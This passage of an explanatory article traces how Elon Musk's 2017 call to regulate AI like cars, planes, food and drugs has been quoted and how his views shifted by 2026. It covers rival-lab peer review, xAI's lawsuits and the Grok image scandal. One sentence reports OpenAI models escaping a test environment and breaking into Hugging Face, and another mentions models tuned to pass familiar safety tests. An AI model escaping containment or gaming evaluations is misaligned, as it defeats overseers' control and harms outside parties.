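Quotation sites also offer little evidence that the tweet is famous. Analytics India Magazine's *10 Best Elon Musk Quote About AI* includes the North Korea tweet, the July speech and the SXSW remarks, but not the regulation tweet. Not everyone who mentions drugs or aircraft when discussing AI rules got the idea from Musk's tweet. Aguirre and colleagues, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had mentioned them before the tweet.

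### How the wording changes

Most errors in repeating the tweet are small. InvestorPlace cut off the last word, leaving "AI should be". TweakTown's *Elon Musk says AI is more dangerous than North Korea* paraphrased the tweet but left out "drugs" and the opening clause, so readers don't see Musk's concession.

DNA India changed the meaning more. It quoted the two tweets in reverse order and reported that Musk had accompanied "these posts" with the poster about machines winning, which he had attached only to the North Korea tweet. The result reads as a single alarmed message in which the rules are a defense against victorious machines, but the regulation tweet itself mentions only a danger to the public.

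The November 2017 post is the easiest to confuse with the tweet because it names the same four industries. A quotation that mentions robotics or the FAA is from the November post. The dates are less confusing, apart from the one-day difference between American time and UTC.

Musk's later statements have also been misquoted. The Washington Times (2024) printed "I have advocated for AI regulation" as a quotation from his SB 1047 post, but Musk had written "I have been an advocate for AI regulation". The change doesn't affect the meaning.

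Writers who quote the tweet need to give its year, because introducing it with "Musk says" can mislead readers about his current position. In February 2025, CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?* asked whether he had abandoned the cause. In 2026 he proposed that rival laboratories review each other's models, with government as a last resort, according to Fortune's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

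### Why it works as a soundbite

People expect a businessman to complain about regulation, so they pay attention when one asks for it. Musk begins the tweet by agreeing with the complaint, so his request sounds reluctant. He used the same opening at SXSW, with Carlson, with Sunak and in the SB 1047 post. He can also claim experience with regulation. He told Carlson that US regulations for a production car would fill the room they were sitting in, and that a rocket launch needed approval from at least half a dozen federal agencies.

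The rest of the tweet is easy to accept, which makes the line easy to repeat. Hardly anyone wants uninspected aircraft, and Musk names no agency, cost or deadline that a listener could object to.

Some readers doubted that Musk's reluctance was sincere. In 2020 Futurism responded to the line about Tesla by observing that industries often argue for their own regulation. Commenters on Slashdot said more bluntly that rules keep startups out, and that if something goes wrong, an established company can say it had asked for help. Their suspicion is reasonable as a general rule, but it fits SB 1047 poorly. The bill's $100 million threshold would have spared most startups and would probably have covered xAI. It would also have covered OpenAI, which opposed the bill and which Musk had sued that month for the second time.

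## Does Musk still hold the view in the tweet?

Musk still believes that AI endangers the public, but he no longer wants government to act first. In 2026 he proposed that AI companies inspect each other's frontier models and that government step in only if this failed. The same year, xAI was in court against two states over their AI laws.

### His statements in 2026

In late April, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a business. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, and Musk didn't know offhand, according to techyes' *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up* (2026), a copy of The Verge's trial coverage. He could have cited the regulation tweet and at least three later posts. The lapse is weak evidence about his opinions, since few people remember what they posted nearly nine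 years ago.

His testimony about his own company, xAI, is more useful. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he agreed that operating for profit "creates some safety risk" for an AI company and that xAI has the same problem. He defended the FAA on similar grounds in 2017.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. He based it on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reports that Musk called the plan "a thoughtful framework overall". FINRA can fine or expel brokers, so a body with the same powers would come close to regulation.

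Musk's own proposal was looser. In an interview that The Economist published on July 23, he said the leading AI companies should hold a call about safety every few weeks and give each other a week or two with new models before releasing them. The government would act only if a company wasn't working to fix a flagged security problem. Fortune reported that he wanted the system to start immediately and thought even six months was a long delay.

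His reason was that an official who lacks "a deep technical understanding" and isn't building frontier AI would struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release. In 2017 his answer to officials' lack of knowledge was different. He told the governors to set up an agency that would first gain insight into the industry. Officials also had more access to the technology by 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* noted that xAI itself signed a voluntary agreement that spring letting the Commerce Department's AI center test its models. Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part.

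On September 1, Musk told G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that the European Union's policy "inhibits progress" for companies, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). He also argued that emerging technologies should be "default legal" instead of "default illegal", in the words of a video description that SmokingJoe reposted in *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation* (2026). He compared startups to seedlings among big trees, as he had with the governors in 2017, and complained that large companies can lobby a country's leaders while startups can't, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026). The speech suited his American hosts, who were pressing other countries not to create new AI regulators.

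The "default legal" rule in Musk's G20 speech excludes the prior approval that drugs and planes need, but he could believe both the speech and the tweet if he was thinking of the rules for cars or food when he wrote the tweet. The speech is harder to reconcile with his 2021 call for an agency like the FAA or the FDA, unless he would make an exception for frontier models. He may well make one, since in the speech he was talking about new technology in general.

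### "Dario is right"

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Musk, who had doubted Amodei on safety in 2020, wrote on X that "Dario is right", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Days before the essay, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

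*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes Amodei's plan, which starts with outside evaluators who have office badges and company laptops. Leading labs would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from democratic governments. Amodei also hoped for agreements with rival powers, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

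At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on September 15, Musk said his three-word post did not endorse all of this. He agreed with Amodei about the danger, which he said might grow exponentially, but was not backing a particular regulatory plan, according to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports the same clarification. The post is good evidence that he still thinks AI is dangerous, as the tweet assumed, but poor evidence that he still wants it regulated like cars, planes, food and drugs.

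He used the rest of the talk to develop his July proposal. Every AI company already has a "test harness", a set of tests that check, for example, whether a model will help build a bioweapon or deliberately deceive people. Musk wanted each company to run its harness on everyone else's models before release. If a developer ignored the problems its rivals found, the rivals could announce that the model was unsafe, and the developer would face enormous legal liability, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's bold AI safety idea* (2026). In reply to companies worried that rivals would use the access to copy their models, he said the copying would show up in the logs.

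Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part as well. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, thought the American and Chinese presidents were unlikely to reach a sweeping deal when they met the following week. Musk said peer review could begin without a meeting of the United Nations General Assembly. In 2020, he wanted national governments and a global body to regulate AI.

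Musk said that more regulation might become necessary over time and that Congress might eventually create a regulator, but that peer review was the most direct step available at the time. He doesn't appear to have offered a different plan between then and early December.

### Rivals as referees

Peer review by rivals is not regulation in the tweet's sense, because no public authority would set or enforce the rules. Government agencies, not rival companies, certify planes and approve drugs. At the summit, Musk compared peer review to film ratings, which the American movie industry created to keep government censors away.

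The idea still has merits. Rival engineers know where models tend to fail and have a commercial reason to look hard for flaws. Musk compared them to proofreaders, who catch mistakes that a writer has stopped seeing. He also worried that developers tune their models to pass familiar tests, which is harder when the tests belong to several other companies.

But a rival has reasons to exaggerate a fault or, if it expects the same in return, to overlook one. Musk himself made the best argument against relying on competitors to stop each other when he said in July 2017 that only a regulator could slow the race between them. Peer review would also need a law that lets the government block a release as a last resort, and Musk has not described one.

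Other labs have preferred different arrangements. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would follow. Both companies were also talking with Google about a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht (2026) explains in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Hassabis's essay, not Musk's interview, prompted those talks. Several big developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show each other unreleased models, and xAI isn't a member.

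These arrangements are voluntary too. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that, until companies settle and publish the details, independent audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticized Amodei's plan for letting a few powerful labs in one country agree on the rules. Musk's plan includes Chinese companies but has the same defect, because a few powerful labs would still agree on the rules.

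### What xAI has done

On December 29, 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of the data they trained on. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

In April xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI claimed the state was trying to dictate what its chatbot, Grok, could say. The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and in May Colorado's legislators replaced the law with a narrower one. Savitt brought up the fight over the law while cross-examining Musk, according to techyes' *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender* (2026).

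Neither law is mainly about catastrophes. California's Senate Bill 53 is, and xAI does not seem to have challenged it. xAI made a similar distinction in Europe in July 2025, when it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the voluntary code is an easy way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. xAI rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, and called parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, and Meta signed none.

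xAI's record on catastrophic risk is not clean either. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a public safety report, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. It published one in August, after criticism from researchers at other labs.

The worst episode began around the end of 2025, when people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women, and in some cases of children, and posted them on X. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026. Musk said users who made illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He also accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok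 from undressing real people in photographs. X announced these restrictions after members of the public had been harmed, which is the sequence Musk had warned the governors about.

### The regulators in the tweet

Musk has also fought the agencies that regulate his four examples, or seen them shrink while he was in government.

On September 17, 2024, three weeks after Musk endorsed SB 1047, the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two rocket launches in 2023. The agency alleged that SpaceX had used a control room and a fuel facility without approval, and had skipped a required check with its launch team. Musk said that SpaceX would sue for "regulatory overreach" and called for the resignation of the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker. Whitaker announced in December that he would leave when Trump took office. Disputing a fine doesn't amount to wanting an agency abolished, but Musk was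 now attacking one of his favorite examples of a good regulator for enforcing the conditions of SpaceX's licenses.

From January to May 2025, Musk was the leading figure in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. In February he said that regulations "should be default gone" and that officials could restore any that turned out to matter. That approach is the opposite of his argument for regulating AI before it did any harm, though he was talking about regulation in general and didn't single out AI.

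That month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was then investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software, dismissed about 4% of its staff, including people who worked on the safety of self-driving cars. The FDA dismissed hundreds of employees, some of whom reviewed brain implants such as those made by Musk's company Neuralink, and soon asked some of them back. In March the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the FDA would cut another 3,500 jobs. His department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors.

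It is hard to tell how responsible Musk was for these cuts. Trump said publicly that he had put Musk in charge of DOGE, but the White House told a court that Musk was an adviser with no authority to make government decisions. The agencies and departments carried out the dismissals, and there is no public evidence that Musk chose which employees to dismiss. He did promote the cuts, and he himself attacked the FAA.

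### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that Musk changed his mind. For years he asked for a government referee, and in 2023 he thought an agency like the FAA was likely. By 2026 he was citing film ratings as a model and doubting that officials could judge AI at all. This explains the G20 speech and his refusal to endorse Amodei's plan, but not his praise of Hassabis's proposal or his remark that Congress might yet create a regulator. He may have decided that industry should go first and government later, without rejecting regulation altogether. Even that would be a large change, because in 2017 he complained that government always arrives late.

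The evidence only partly supports the defense that Musk has been consistent, opposing particular rules while wanting oversight of catastrophic risks. In his 2017 remarks to the governors, he already combined a call for AI rules with complaints about other regulation. xAI's choices also mostly fit this view, since it accepted the European chapter on safety and agreed to government testing, but went to court over rules on training data and discrimination. However, Musk's plan for catastrophic risks, including bioweapons, is peer review, and he wants government to wait. The late report on Grok 4 doesn't fit the defense either. The tweet also covered more than catastrophic risks. It called for regulating "a danger to the public" and gave as examples cars and food, which harm people a few at a time.

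Savitt suggested at the trial that Musk's position follows his interests, implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in control, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Self-interest could easily explain both xAI's lawsuits and peer review, which would give xAI an early look at stronger rivals' models. In July, Musk had admitted that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). At the All-In Summit he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking investors how many shares they wanted. In April, SpaceX, which owns xAI, had been preparing its own share sale.

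Self-interest explains Musk's positions less well than it first seems to. He backed SB 1047 when he already owned xAI, which the bill would probably have covered. Peer review would let competitors search Grok for faults and publish them, a serious risk given Grok's history. A slowdown at the frontier should help a company that is behind, yet Musk declined to support Amodei's plan for one. That refusal could also be selfish, since SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google and might earn less if they slowed down. But self-interest could have explained support for the plan just as easily, so his refusal is weak evidence of it.
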